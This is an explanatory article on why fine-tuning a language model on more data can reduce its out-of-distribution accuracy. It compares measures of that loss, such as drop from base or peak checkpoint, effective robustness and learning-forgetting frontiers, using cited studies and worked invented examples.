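# Why fine-tuning a language model on more data can lower its out-of-distribution accuracy, and how the loss is measured

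## Fine-tuning, out-of-distribution tests and the ways a dataset can grow

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of a word) that might come next. Developers build such a model in stages. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) describes the first stage, pretraining, as training in next-word prediction on enormous collections of text, mostly from the web. The result is a base model. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers then train the base model on a much smaller set of example inputs, each paired with the output they want.

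Fine-tuning usually makes a model better at whatever the examples demonstrate, but it can make the model worse elsewhere, and more fine-tuning does not always help. *EvoLM* (Qi, Nie and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned small models on increasing numbers of mathematics problems and found that accuracy on mathematics kept rising while accuracy on other kinds of reasoning fluctuated. Researchers mean different things by "more fine-tuning" and "elsewhere", so similar results may concern different problems.

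### How training changes a model

Training needs a number for how wrong the model is. For language models this is the cross-entropy loss: at each position in a text, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 0.05 gives a loss of 3.0. The training procedure averages these values over the $T$ tokens of a batch:

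$$L = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} -\log p(w_{t+1} \mid w_{1:t})$$

The symbol $w_{1:t}$ stands for the true text up to position $t$. The model makes each prediction from this true text, even if its earlier guesses would have been wrong. Perplexity, a common score for how well a model predicts a text, is $e$ raised to the power of the average loss. Lower values of both loss and perplexity are better.

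The model's behaviour depends on its weights, or parameters, of which there are millions or billions. The gradient of the loss has one entry per weight and gives the rate at which the loss changes as that weight increases. A gradient step moves all the weights a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{old}} - \eta \, \nabla L(\theta_{\text{old}})$$

The factor $\eta$ is the learning rate. A rate that is too high makes the steps overshoot, and one that is too low makes training take too long (Tsvetkov, 2022). Most current training runs also rescale the gradient for each weight, but the learning rate still sets the overall size of the step. The batch size is the number of examples used in each step. An epoch is one full pass over the training set, and the update budget is the total number of steps in a run.

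The loss in this formula is computed only from the current batch. A step computed on medical questions lowers the loss on medical questions, but no term in the formula keeps the model's French from getting worse. Its French may stay as good or even improve, but plain fine-tuning includes no test of it.

Mechanically, SFT is close to a continuation of pretraining. According to Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the loss function stays the same, but developers mask the prompt so that only the tokens of the desired answer count towards the loss. Batches are also smaller. For the 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2, an openly documented model, a pretraining batch held 1,024 rows of 4,096 tokens, or about 4.2 million tokens, while a fine-tuning batch held 256 prompts with their answers. The learning rate usually drops by a factor of ten to a hundred. OLMo 2's peak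 rate fell by a factor of thirty, from $3 \times 10^{-4}$ in pretraining to $1 \times 10^{-5}$ in SFT. Lambert attributes the lower rate to the small dataset, the small batches and a starting model that is already good. These conventions vary between models. Olmo 3, the successor, used an SFT rate five to eight times that of OLMo 2, partly because its developers packed several examples into each training sequence.

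The change in behaviour can still be large. Lambert prompted the base version of Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's largest model of 2024, with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It continued with George W. Bush, then went on to Florida's governor, a treaty on plant varieties and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, a model that had gone through SFT and further training stages, answered in two sentences and stopped. The base model evidently had the fact already, and the later training mostly added the habit of answering a question.

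### Two meanings of "out of distribution"

Researchers check whether fine-tuning worked by testing the model on examples that they kept out of training. The test is in-distribution (ID) if these examples come from the same source as the fine-tuning data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if they differ systematically from that data. This definition of OOD covers two separate cases.

One kind of out-of-distribution (OOD) test is a shifted version of the trained task. Fesser, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Post-Training Shapes Biological Reasoning Models*, fine-tuned models on three biological tasks and built the OOD tests this way. For predicting what a protein does, they held out two species. For choosing a drug target, they trained on four diseases and tested on a fifth, the liver cancer hepatoblastoma. For tracing how a genetic variant leads to disease, they tested on molecular networks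 absent from the training set. The question format and the skill stay the same, and only the biology is new. A new style of question about familiar biology would also be this kind of shift.

In the other case, the test has little to do with the fine-tuning. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) trained models to follow instructions, partly on a dataset of conversations, and then tested them on ten standard benchmarks, including ARC (school science questions), PIQA (everyday physical common sense) and HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation of a passage). Fine-tuning on conversations isn't meant to improve a model's physical common sense, so the test measures whether the model has kept the common sense it already had.

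Papers use "OOD" in two senses, and *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (Rofin, Varre and Flammarion, 2026) is unusual in distinguishing them. It uses the term for tasks not directly related to instruction following, and notes that some earlier work used it for examples similar to the training data but different in certain properties.

Testing a fine-tuned model on a shifted version of its task measures generalization, while testing it on an unrelated task measures retention. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on questions about American tax law. If the model then scores poorly on British tax questions, it may only have learned rules too specific to America, because the base model may never have answered British tax questions well. If it scores poorly on arithmetic that the base model used to get right, it has become worse at something it could already do. Rofin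 and colleagues define catastrophic forgetting as a fine-tuned model having a lower loss than the base model on the fine-tuning data and a much higher loss on the OOD data. That definition suits retention tests, but it would miss a model whose score on British tax law first rose well above the base model's and then fell halfway back.

Some test suites measure both generalization and retention. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned on mathematics and report an average over four OOD benchmarks: predicting the output of short Python functions, logical reasoning from contradictory statements, multi-step commonsense questions, and mathematical word problems about tables. The word problems are close to a shifted version of the training task, while the commonsense questions are much further from it. A change in the average could therefore reflect a change in either generalization or retention.

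### Overfitting and erosion

A fall in OOD accuracy is easy to confuse with overfitting. *Generalization*, a chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, defines overfitting as fitting the training data more closely than the distribution behind it. The usual symptom is a wide gap between performance on the training examples and on held-out examples from the same source, which the companion chapter *Generalization in Deep Learning* calls the generalization gap. This gap can widen while the model improves, as when training accuracy rises from 90% to 99% and held-out accuracy rises from 80% to 82%. The harm starts when held-out ID accuracy begins to fall.

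Erosion is a fall in the OOD score relative to a stated baseline, such as the base model, an earlier checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights from partway through training) or a model fine-tuned on less data. It can happen without a fall in the ID score. In the genetic-variant task of Fesser and colleagues, the smaller model's ID accuracy kept rising until about the sixteenth epoch, but its accuracy on unseen molecular networks peaked between the second and fourth epochs.

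The standard way to guard against overfitting is to stop training when the score on a held-out ID set stops improving. A developer who did this with the genetic-variant model would have trained well past the point where it performed best on new networks, and the ID curve would not have shown the problem.

### Examples, epochs and steps

"Training on more data" sounds like a single change, but it usually changes at least two things. The number of gradient steps in a run is

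$$\text{steps} = \frac{\text{examples} \times \text{epochs}}{\text{batch size}}$$

so at a fixed batch size and a single epoch, a bigger dataset always means a longer run. Take a batch size of 100:

| Distinct examples | Epochs | Gradient steps |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 1 | 500 |
| 400,000 | 1 | 4,000 |
| 50,000 | 8 | 4,000 |

Suppose the model trained once on 400,000 examples does worse on an OOD test than the model trained once on 50,000. The content of the extra examples might be the cause, but so might the longer training, which takes eight times as many steps away from the base model. The run with 50,000 examples and eight epochs helps to separate these explanations. If it does as badly as the 400,000-example run, the length of training is the likely cause. If it does much worse, repetition does harm of its own. If it does fine, the likely cause is the content of the other 350,000 examples.

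Stopping the 400,000-example run after 500 steps is not quite the same control as finishing a 50,000-example run, though both use 50,000 examples and stopping early can save compute. Most developers lower the learning rate over the course of training, so at step 500 the rate is small in the short run but still near its peak in the long one. Rofin and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping the rate constant after a brief warm-up.

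Qi and colleagues varied the number of examples and the number of epochs separately, which makes their experiment more informative than most. In one series they trained for a single epoch on 50,000 to 400,000 examples, and in the other they trained for 1 to 32 epochs on 100,000 examples. Their 1-billion-parameter model used a batch size of 128, so the largest single-epoch run took 3,125 steps. Only the four-epoch run in the other series took the same number. The 32-epoch run took 25,000 steps, eight times as many as the largest single-epoch run.

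The same arithmetic limits one comparison by Fesser and colleagues. They describe their single-epoch protein experiment, with 4,000 to 20,000 examples, as "fixed compute, variable data", but at a constant batch size the number of steps rises fivefold across that range, so the compute is not fixed. They also trained on the full 20,000 examples for 1 to 32 epochs and concluded that adding data is safer than adding epochs. But the longest run in the data series is the shortest run in the epoch series, so the data series never reached the step counts at which problems appeared in the epoch series. The comparison therefore cannot show that fresh examples would have been safer over the same number of steps.

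Training runs on the same number of examples can also differ in their number of steps and amount of training signal. Doubling the batch size halves the number of steps for the same data. Because only answer tokens count towards the loss, 50,000 worked solutions of several hundred tokens each contain far more training signal than 50,000 one-word labels.

### The pretraining token budget

Fine-tuning also depends on where it starts, and base models differ enormously in how much text went into them. The usual yardstick is the ratio of pretraining tokens to parameters. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, asked how best to spend a fixed amount of computation. The cost of pretraining is roughly $6ND$ arithmetic operations, where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of tokens, so a larger model has to make do with less text.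 They trained more than 400 models and fitted the final loss with

$$L(N, D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

in which $E$ is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because text is partly unpredictable. The other two terms are the penalties for too few parameters and too little data. Their conclusion was that parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion. By their estimates a 1-billion-parameter model should get 20.2 billion tokens and a 10-billion-parameter model 205.1 billion, hence the rule of thumb of about 20 tokens per parameter.

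They tested the prediction with Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens. Training it took the same amount of computation as the earlier Gopher, which was four times larger and trained on far less text. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark, compared with Gopher's 60.0%. The ratio of training tokens to parameters has held up reasonably well. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) repeats the fit with three ways of counting the parameters and gets about 20 each time. However, *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, cites work in which better data lowers the best ratio.

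Developers of small models now ignore the 2022 rule because it counts only the cost of training, and a model that will answer millions of requests also costs money every time it runs. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that training a small model far longer than the rule recommends can save money overall, because the resulting model is cheaper to use. Meta's Llama Team (2024), in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, deliberately trained Llama-3-8B, which has 8 billion parameters, on about 15 trillion tokens instead of the 160 billion the rule recommends.

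| Model | Parameters | Pretraining tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | about 1 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | about 39 |
| Llama-3-8B | 8 billion | 15 trillion | about 1,900 |
| OLMo-1B | 1 billion | 3 trillion | about 3,000 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 1.7 billion | 36 trillion | about 21,000 |

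The last two rows matter most for fine-tuning research. OLMo-1B is the main test case of Springer and colleagues, and Qwen3-1.7B is the smaller of the two main models that Fesser and colleagues fine-tuned. Qi and colleagues pretrained their own models and stopped at 320 tokens per parameter for the 1-billion-parameter size. Results from one of these models may not carry over to another.

In the formula fitted in the 2022 work, the data term keeps shrinking as $D$ grows, so training on tokens beyond the ratio always lowers the pretraining loss, but with diminishing returns. "Overtrained" in this sense means that the extra training is an inefficient use of compute, not that it harms the model. However, the formula describes the base model before fine-tuning. Springer and colleagues use "catastrophic overtraining" for the stronger claim that, past some point, extra pretraining leaves the model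 worse after fine-tuning.

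## How a loss of out-of-distribution accuracy is measured

To say that fine-tuning made a model worse, a researcher needs something to compare it with, and different comparisons can give different verdicts on the same run. Take an invented model that a developer fine-tunes on American tax questions and tests on British ones:

| Gradient steps | ID accuracy (American) | OOD accuracy (British) |
|---|---|---|
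| 0 (base model) | 55% | 48% |
| 500 | 70% | 56% |
| 1,000 | 85% | 68% |
| 4,000 | 90% | 66% |

After 4,000 steps, accuracy on British questions is 18 points higher than the base model's and 2 points lower than it was after 1,000 steps. A paper could accurately report this run as a large gain or as a loss, depending on which baseline it used.

### The drop from the base model and from the best checkpoint

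The simplest measure subtracts the fine-tuned model's OOD accuracy from the base model's:

$$D_{\text{base}} = A_{\text{base}} - A_{\text{tuned}}$$

A positive value means the model now scores lower than it did before fine-tuning. This is the natural measure of retention. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues, 2026) uses it to compare MMLU accuracy before and after training on long worked solutions, to check whether the training damaged general knowledge.

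A base model's score can understate its knowledge if the model doesn't answer in the format the test expects. A fine-tuned model that has learned the format can then score higher even if it has lost some of that knowledge. Kopiczko and colleagues reduced this problem on MMLU by putting five solved examples in the prompt and comparing the probabilities each model gave to the answer choices, so neither model had to write out a full answer.

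A base model that loses more accuracy in fine-tuning can still produce the better fine-tuned model. Suppose one base model falls from 60% to 58% after fine-tuning, while another falls from 66% to 62%. The second has the larger drop but is still the better model to use. Springer and colleagues fine-tuned checkpoints of OLMo-1B to answer questions about images. On some text benchmarks, more pretraining widened the gap between the base model and its fine-tuned version without lowering the fine-tuned model's score. On PIQA, the fine-tuned model's score fell as well. Only the PIQA result is catastrophic overtraining, since the gap can also widen when both models improve but the base model improves faster.

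The drop from the base model also misses a score that rises and then partly falls back, as in the tax example. For that, the baseline has to be the best checkpoint of the run:

$$D_{\text{peak}} = \max_{s \le T} A_s - A_T$$

Here $A_s$ is the OOD accuracy after $s$ steps and $T$ is the last step. In the example, $D_{\text{base}}$ is −18 and $D_{\text{peak}}$ is 2. The same formula works for models trained on increasing amounts of data, with the best dataset size in place of the best checkpoint.

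$D_{\text{peak}}$ is almost never zero, even for a model that has lost no accuracy. Suppose ten checkpoints all have a true accuracy of 60%, and each measurement has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 2 points. The highest of the ten scores will be about 63% on average, so the final checkpoint will seem to have lost about 3 points on average. A researcher can avoid this bias by finding the peak on one half of the OOD questions and measuring the drop on the other half. It also helps to repeat the whole run and check that the peak comes at about the same point in training.

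### Effective robustness

A third comparison asks whether OOD accuracy is as high as the model's ID accuracy would lead one to expect. Taori and colleagues proposed it in 2020, in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*. They tested 204 image classifiers on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, and on shifted versions of it. Among ordinary models trained only on ImageNet, those with higher ID accuracy also had higher OOD accuracy, and the relation was regular enough to describe with a line. Effective robustness is a model's distance above or below that line:

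$$\rho = A_{\text{OOD}} - \beta(A_{\text{ID}})$$

The function $\beta$ gives the OOD accuracy that the baseline models' trend predicts at a given ID accuracy. A positive $\rho$ means that the model has higher OOD accuracy than a baseline model with the same ID accuracy typically has.

Suppose that for the tax questions the baseline line is

$$\beta(A_{\text{ID}}) = 0.8 \times A_{\text{ID}} - 5$$

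with accuracies in percentage points. After 500 steps the model has 70% ID accuracy, for which the line predicts 51% on British questions. The model scores 56%, so its effective robustness is +5. After 4,000 steps its ID accuracy is 90%, the prediction is 67%, and the model scores 66%. Its effective robustness is now −1. Between these two checkpoints the model gained 10 points of OOD accuracy while its effective robustness fell by 6.

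Effective robustness can therefore fall without a loss of accuracy. Here it fell because the later part of training raised American accuracy without the usual gain in British accuracy. That may matter to someone trying to explain what the model learned, but a user with British tax questions would still prefer the checkpoint at 4,000 steps to the one at 500.

The example is simplified in one respect. Taori and colleagues did not fit their line to raw percentages. They first applied the logit transform to both accuracies, written as fractions between 0 and 1:

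$$\operatorname{logit}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The transform stretches the scale near 0 and 1. A change from 90% to 95% accuracy, which halves the errors, therefore counts as larger than a change from 50% to 55%, which removes only a tenth of them. A straight line in raw percentages also gives odd predictions near 100%. The one above predicts 75% OOD accuracy for a model that answers every ID question correctly.

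Whether the baseline line is fitted to raw accuracies or on the logit scale can change the sign of a model's effective robustness, which is its out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy minus the accuracy the line predicts. Suppose one baseline model has 70% in-distribution (ID) and 51% OOD accuracy, and another has 90% and 67%. At 97% ID accuracy, the raw line through these two points predicts 72.6% OOD accuracy, and the logit line predicts about 79.3%. A model that scores 97% ID and 76% OOD therefore has an effective robustness of +3.4 percentage points by the raw line and −3.3 by the logit line. Fine-tuned models often have very high ID accuracy, where the two lines differ most.

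In *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), Miller and colleagues used a similar transform on many more datasets and kinds of model. They often found a strong linear relation between ID and OOD accuracy, but some shifts gave a weak relation or none. A researcher therefore has to check that a line exists for the two tests before measuring distances from it. A line is more likely to exist when the OOD test is a shifted version of the trained task than when it is an unrelated task. For example, there's little reason to expect accuracy on tax law to predict accuracy on arithmetic.

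Which models should define the line is also less clear for language models. The original baseline was a set of classifiers trained only on the ID data, but a pretrained language model has already seen text on nearly every subject. A researcher could instead fit the line to smaller fine-tuned models or to models trained from scratch on the task. These two baselines may give different lines, so the same model could be above one and below the other.

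### Loss on pretraining text

Accuracy benchmarks cover a small part of what a base model can do, and small models score close to chance on many of them. Researchers who train small models therefore often measure forgetting with the loss on held-out pretraining text. If $L_{\text{PT}}$ is this loss, the damage from fine-tuning is

$$F = L_{\text{PT}}(\theta_{\text{tuned}}) - L_{\text{PT}}(\theta_{\text{base}})$$

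where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights. A rise of $F$ in the loss multiplies perplexity by $e^{F}$, so a rise of 0.1 makes perplexity about 10.5% higher.

In their controlled experiments, Springer and colleagues measured perplexity on C4, the web text they had used to pretrain their models. They preferred perplexity to accuracy because it is smoother and less noisy. If a model's confidence in the right answer falls from 40% to 30%, its perplexity rises, but its accuracy may not change.

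They treat a rise in C4 perplexity as a possible sign of lost knowledge, and say that other factors may also lower downstream performance. Their caution is sensible, because the loss can overstate or understate the damage. Fine-tuning on polite, well-organised answers makes a model assign higher probability to that kind of text, so its loss on an untidy web page may rise even if it can still recall every fact on the page. A severe decline in a narrow skill, on the other hand, hardly changes the average loss. If the skill matters for one token in a thousand, and the loss on those tokens doubles from 2 to 4, the overall loss rises by only 0.002.

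A fine-tuned model's loss on pretraining text measures what it has retained from pretraining more than how well it generalizes, so a study that reports only this loss gives little evidence about how the model performs on shifted versions of the fine-tuning task.

### The learning-forgetting frontier

One fine-tuning run is weak evidence of how prone a base model is to forgetting, because the result depends on the learning rate. At a low rate, the model keeps its earlier abilities nearly intact but learns little. A high rate may increase both learning and forgetting. If two base models are each fine-tuned once, the one that forgets less may have done so because it learned less.

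Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, deal with this by fine-tuning each base model many times with different settings. Each run gives two numbers: the loss on held-out fine-tuning data, $L_{\text{FT}}$, and the loss on held-out pretraining text, $L_{\text{PT}}$. They define the learning-forgetting tradeoff of a base model as the set of all these pairs:

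$$\{(L_{\text{PT}}(\theta_{\text{FT}}),\, L_{\text{FT}}(\theta_{\text{FT}})) : \theta_{\text{FT}} \in \Theta_{\text{FT}}(\theta_{\text{PT}})\}$$

The set $\Theta_{\text{FT}}(\theta_{\text{PT}})$ contains all the models that fine-tuning can produce from the base model $\theta_{\text{PT}}$. In practice, it contains only the models that the researchers trained. The frontier consists of the runs that no other run beats on one loss without being worse on the other. For the smaller models, the sweep covered learning rates from $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-2}$. The whole project took more than 3,500 fine-tuning runs.

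To turn two frontiers into a single comparison, Watts and colleagues find the lowest fine-tuning loss that each base model reached. They then take the highest of these values as a common threshold:

$$\tau = \max_i \; \min_{\theta \in \Theta_i} L_{\text{FT}}(\theta)$$

Here $\Theta_i$ is the set of runs from base model $i$. Every base model has at least one run that meets the threshold. Among the runs that do, they report the lowest pretraining loss for each base model. Some invented numbers show how this works:

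| Learning rate | Model A: $L_{\text{FT}}$ | Model A: $L_{\text{PT}}$ | Model B: $L_{\text{FT}}$ | Model B: $L_{\text{PT}}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 2.2 | 3.45 | 2.3 | 3.42 |
| Medium | 2.0 | 3.55 | 2.1 | 3.46 |
| High | 1.9 | 3.80 | 2.0 | 3.90 |

Model A's lowest fine-tuning loss is 1.9 and model B's is 2.0, so the threshold is 2.0. At that threshold, A has a much lower pretraining loss than B, 3.55 compared with 3.90. But a developer who would accept a fine-tuning loss of 2.1 should choose B, which then has a pretraining loss of 3.46.

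The threshold is always the limit of the base model that learned the task least well, and that model may have to forget a lot to reach it. Adding a third, weaker base model would raise the threshold and could reverse the ranking of the first two. The full frontier doesn't have this problem, so it is more informative than the single number taken from it.

A frontier shows the results available to a developer who considers both losses when choosing settings. Most developers tune only for the new task and may get worse results than those on the frontier. A frontier can also look worse than it should if the sweep was too narrow, for example because it left out a better learning rate. And because each point is the best of many runs, some points will look better than they should by chance.

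For their largest model, with about 1 billion parameters, Watts and colleagues measured the drop in average score on ten benchmarks instead of the pretraining loss, at a fine-tuning loss that they judged reasonable. Before fine-tuning, one base model scored 43.2, and the other, pretrained with their sharpness-reducing method, scored 42.9. Watts and colleagues measured both drops from 43.2, which adds 0.3 points to the second model's drop. The pretraining loss, used for the small models, measures general damage to next-word prediction. The benchmark average is easier to relate to ordinary abilities, but it can hide a large fall on one benchmark.

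### Nested subsets and complete runs

To tell whether the amount of fine-tuning data caused a change in any of these measures, readers also need to know how the researchers built the training sets and runs.

If a researcher draws 1,000 examples for one run and a separate 10,000 for another, the two sets differ in content as well as size. Researchers usually address this by nesting the sets, so that each larger set contains all the examples in the smaller one and adds new ones. Kopiczko and colleagues drew nested sets that doubled in size from 200 to 51,200 examples, from a collection that covered mathematics, coding, instruction following and conversation.

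Luck can still affect the results when the training sets are nested. Every set contains the same 200 examples, so if they happen to be unusually good, the small runs benefit most and the advantage shrinks as the sets grow. Random draws also change the mix of example types. If 5% of the collection is of one type, a random set of 200 will contain about 10 examples of it, but 5 or 15 would not be surprising. Drawing several independent chains of nested sets would show how much luck matters.

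In *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, Oh and Gobet (2026) trained models to predict people's choices in 160 psychology experiments. They controlled the mixture by including all 160 experiments in each nested subset, from a sixteenth of the data up to the full set, so a larger subset has more participants from the same experiments. This makes the effect of size easier to interpret, but Oh and Gobet point out that their design can't show the effect of adding new kinds of experiment, which might matter more for performance on unfamiliar ones.

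Researchers also have to choose between testing several checkpoints of one long run and training a separate model for each amount of data. Checkpoints require almost no extra compute, but most come from the middle of a learning-rate schedule, so they are a poor substitute for shorter runs. Kopiczko and colleagues trained a new model from the base model for every combination of dataset size and number of epochs, each with its own complete schedule. This takes far more compute but gives a much cleaner comparison.

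The same problem arises when comparing amounts of pretraining. The public OLMo-1B checkpoints that Springer and colleagues fine-tuned all came from one pretraining run, so checkpoints trained on more tokens had also reached a lower learning rate. They acknowledged this and pretrained much smaller models in separate runs, lowering the learning rate to zero in each. These models are a better test of the effect of the number of tokens, though they had at most 90 million parameters.

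### What to hold equal

Two fine-tuned models usually differ in several ways, and researchers choose one quantity to keep the same in both. Keeping the number of training steps the same rules out the length of training as an explanation. Kopiczko and colleagues did this with a batch size of one. For example, they compared 1 epoch on 51,200 examples with 16 epochs on 3,200.

After the same number of steps, however, one model may have learned the task well while another has learned little of it and so has probably forgotten little. Watts and colleagues instead compare models at the same fine-tuning loss, to measure how much each one forgets for the same amount of learning. This comparison is better for choosing a base model, but it doesn't control the number of steps or the learning rate, which may differ a lot between the matched runs.

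Comparing models at the same loss can also mislead when the runs repeat their data many times. In experiments by Kopiczko and colleagues, extra epochs raised the loss on held-out fine-tuning examples because the models became confident in their own wordings, yet accuracy on mathematics competitions and graduate-level science questions rose. A barely trained model and a heavily trained one could therefore have the same held-out loss but quite different abilities. Watts and colleagues largely avoid this problem because their runs last at most one epoch.

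Another method is to compare the out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy of two models with equal in-distribution (ID) accuracy on the trained task. This is the method closest to effective robustness, but it doesn't require fitting a line to the ID and OOD accuracy of baseline models. ID accuracy stops being informative once models reach a ceiling. Two models at 99% may differ greatly in how long they took to reach that accuracy and how much OOD accuracy they lost.

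Experimenters must also decide how to set the learning rate. Using the same rate for every base model makes it easier to attribute differences in results to the models, but the rate may suit one model better than another. Tuning the rate for each model is closer to what developers do. Kopiczko and colleagues tuned the rate once per base model, for a single epoch on 51,200 examples, and used it for every run with that model. Any bias from this choice would favour a single pass over the large dataset, so it makes their finding in favour of repetition more convincing.

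All of these comparisons also need repeated runs. Training involves random choices, such as the order of the examples, so a different random seed gives a slightly different model. Springer and colleagues averaged three fine-tuning runs and plotted error bars, which is important when the reported falls are only 2 or 3 points. They didn't repeat the pretraining, so their runs can't show whether another OLMo-1B, pretrained from a different seed, would start to get worse after the same number of tokens.

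Small tests are another source of noise. The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a popular test of mathematical reasoning, has 30 problems a year, so a single problem is worth 3.3 points. A model with a true accuracy of 40% and one attempt at each problem has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.4 \times 0.6}{30}} \approx 0.09$$

or about 9 points. Kopiczko and colleagues generated 16 answers to each AIME problem, which averages out the randomness in the answers but not the luck of which 30 problems are in the test. Comparing models on the same problems removes part of that luck, because a hard set is hard for both of them.

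### Choosing a checkpoint on in-distribution data

Most training runs produce many checkpoints, but a paper usually reports only one, typically the one that scores best on held-out in-distribution data. This choice affects the measured loss of out-of-distribution accuracy.

The rule can pick a checkpoint well past the OOD peak, as it would have for the genetic-variant model of Fesser and colleagues. In the tax example, it picks the 4,000-step checkpoint, which causes the 2-point loss.

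The rule can also hide erosion. Suppose ID accuracy peaks after 800 steps because the model starts to overfit, and OOD accuracy starts to fall after 1,000. The developer keeps the 800-step checkpoint and sees no erosion. This is fine if the goal is a good model, but it doesn't show that longer training is harmless.

Comparisons between dataset sizes can confound the effect of more data with that of longer training. On a small dataset a model overfits early, so selecting the checkpoint by ID accuracy gives an early one. On a large dataset ID accuracy keeps rising, so the same rule gives a late one. If the second model does worse on the OOD test, the cause could be the extra training steps rather than the extra data. Reporting the number of steps at the chosen checkpoint, or better, OOD accuracy throughout training, would reveal the difference in training length.

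Choosing the learning rate on ID data has the same effect. Springer and colleagues found that higher rates often improved performance on the fine-tuned task, up to a point, but raised C4 perplexity more. Tuning for the task alone can therefore select a more damaging rate. They also describe how this could distort a comparison between base models with different amounts of pretraining. If the best rate falls quickly as pretraining grows, the lower rate can offset the model's greater sensitivity to fine-tuning, and both ID and OOD performance improve. If it falls slowly, ID performance may improve while OOD performance gets worse.

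Held-out in-distribution loss can be a poor guide to which model is better at what the developer cares about. Kopiczko and colleagues compared two ways of training a 7-billion-parameter model for 51,200 steps. The model trained for one epoch averaged 17% on their reasoning benchmarks. The model trained for 32 epochs on a smaller dataset averaged 39%, partly because it had learned to finish its answers. But its held-out loss was much higher, so a developer who selected on that loss would have rejected it.

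An OOD validation set would help with all of these cases, but it has to be separate from the OOD test set. If a researcher picks the checkpoint with the best test score, the reported score is too high for the same reason that $D_{\text{peak}}$ is too large.

### Models that look alike in distribution

The psychology study shows how little an ID score can reveal. Oh and Gobet fine-tuned fourteen base models, with 135 million to 14 billion parameters, to predict each person's next choice in Psych-101. This dataset contains 10.7 million choices by more than 60,000 people, written out as text. The ID test used new participants in familiar experiments. The OOD test used eighteen experiments that were not in the training data, taken from a later collection, Psych-201. The models still had to predict choices, so the OOD test used a shifted version of the trained task rather than testing an unrelated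 ability.

The score is the average negative log-likelihood, the same kind of loss as in training, so lower is better. Oh and Gobet concentrate on eight models from the Qwen3 and Llama 3 families, which can all read equally long transcripts. On familiar experiments they scored between 0.509 and 0.537, a range of 0.028. On new experiments they scored between 0.788 and 1.033, a range of 0.244. Someone who saw only the results on familiar experiments might reasonably choose the smallest model to save money, and would get much worse predictions for new experiments.

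Part of this contrast could come from the tests themselves. The new experiments include a few with open-ended numerical answers, where losses are large and can differ more. But the pattern remains when Oh and Gobet leave those out and rescale the rest, so that 0 means guessing and 1 means perfect prediction:

$$\frac{\ln k - \text{loss}}{\ln k}$$

Here $k$ is the number of options the participant had. On this scale, the eight models score from 0.45 to 0.48 on familiar experiments and from 0.26 to 0.45 on new ones.

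Effective robustness would not work well here because the eight fine-tuned models' ID losses are too close together to predict OOD loss precisely. A line through the best and worst models has a slope of nearly 9, so an error of 0.01 in the ID loss would change the predicted OOD loss by almost 0.09.

In the study, all fourteen fine-tuned models beat Qwen3-14B, the best model without fine-tuning, on familiar experiments, but only three beat it on new ones. This comparison doesn't show that fine-tuning made the other eleven worse at new experiments, because Qwen3-14B is larger than thirteen of the fourteen fine-tuned models, and larger models in the study were better at new experiments even before fine-tuning.

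Erosion should be measured against each model's own base version. By that measure, all eight of the main models improved on average on the new experiments. The smallest Qwen3 model went from 1.03 to 0.92 and the largest from 0.87 to 0.79, where lower is better. Fine-tuning nearly removed the differences between small and large models on familiar experiments but left most of them in place on new ones, so the models differed in how well they generalized.

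The average hides some individual losses. In a version of the Stroop task, a classic test in which the meaning of a word can interfere with naming its colour, Qwen3-1.7B got worse, going from 0.28 before fine-tuning to 0.63 after (lower is better), while the other four Qwen3 models improved. Repeating the training run would help show whether the 1.7-billion-parameter model is unusual or the result was an accident of one run.

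The study also varied the amount of training data. For the 14-billion-parameter model, successive doublings of the training set lowered the ID loss by smaller amounts (0.016, 0.013, 0.009 and 0.008). Oh and Gobet report these results only for familiar experiments, so the results don't show whether the OOD loss also kept falling.

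## What happens to accuracy as the fine-tuning set grows

In-distribution (ID) accuracy usually rises with more fine-tuning and then levels off. Out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy is less predictable. In some experiments it rises to a plateau, in others it peaks and then falls, and in a few it falls first and recovers later. The experiments also differ in whether they add new examples, repeat old ones, or vary the mix of the two over a fixed number of steps.

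### New examples, each seen once

In their single-epoch series, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter model on sets of 50,000 to 400,000 mathematics problems. They had pretrained the model on 160 billion tokens of educational web text, and then on 42 billion tokens of mathematical text mixed with 8 billion tokens of web text to limit forgetting. As the fine-tuning set grew, accuracy on held-out mathematics rose steadily, but the OOD average fluctuated, and some larger sets gave lower scores than smaller ones.

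These fluctuations are hard to interpret because the OOD scores were low. After one pass over 100,000 examples, the model solved 12.8% of the mathematics problems and 23.8% of the OOD questions, with one attempt at each. Two of the four OOD benchmarks have only two or three possible answers per question, so a model that guessed on those and failed every question on the other two would average about 21%. A change of one or two percentage points could mean only that the model gave a valid answer more or less often.

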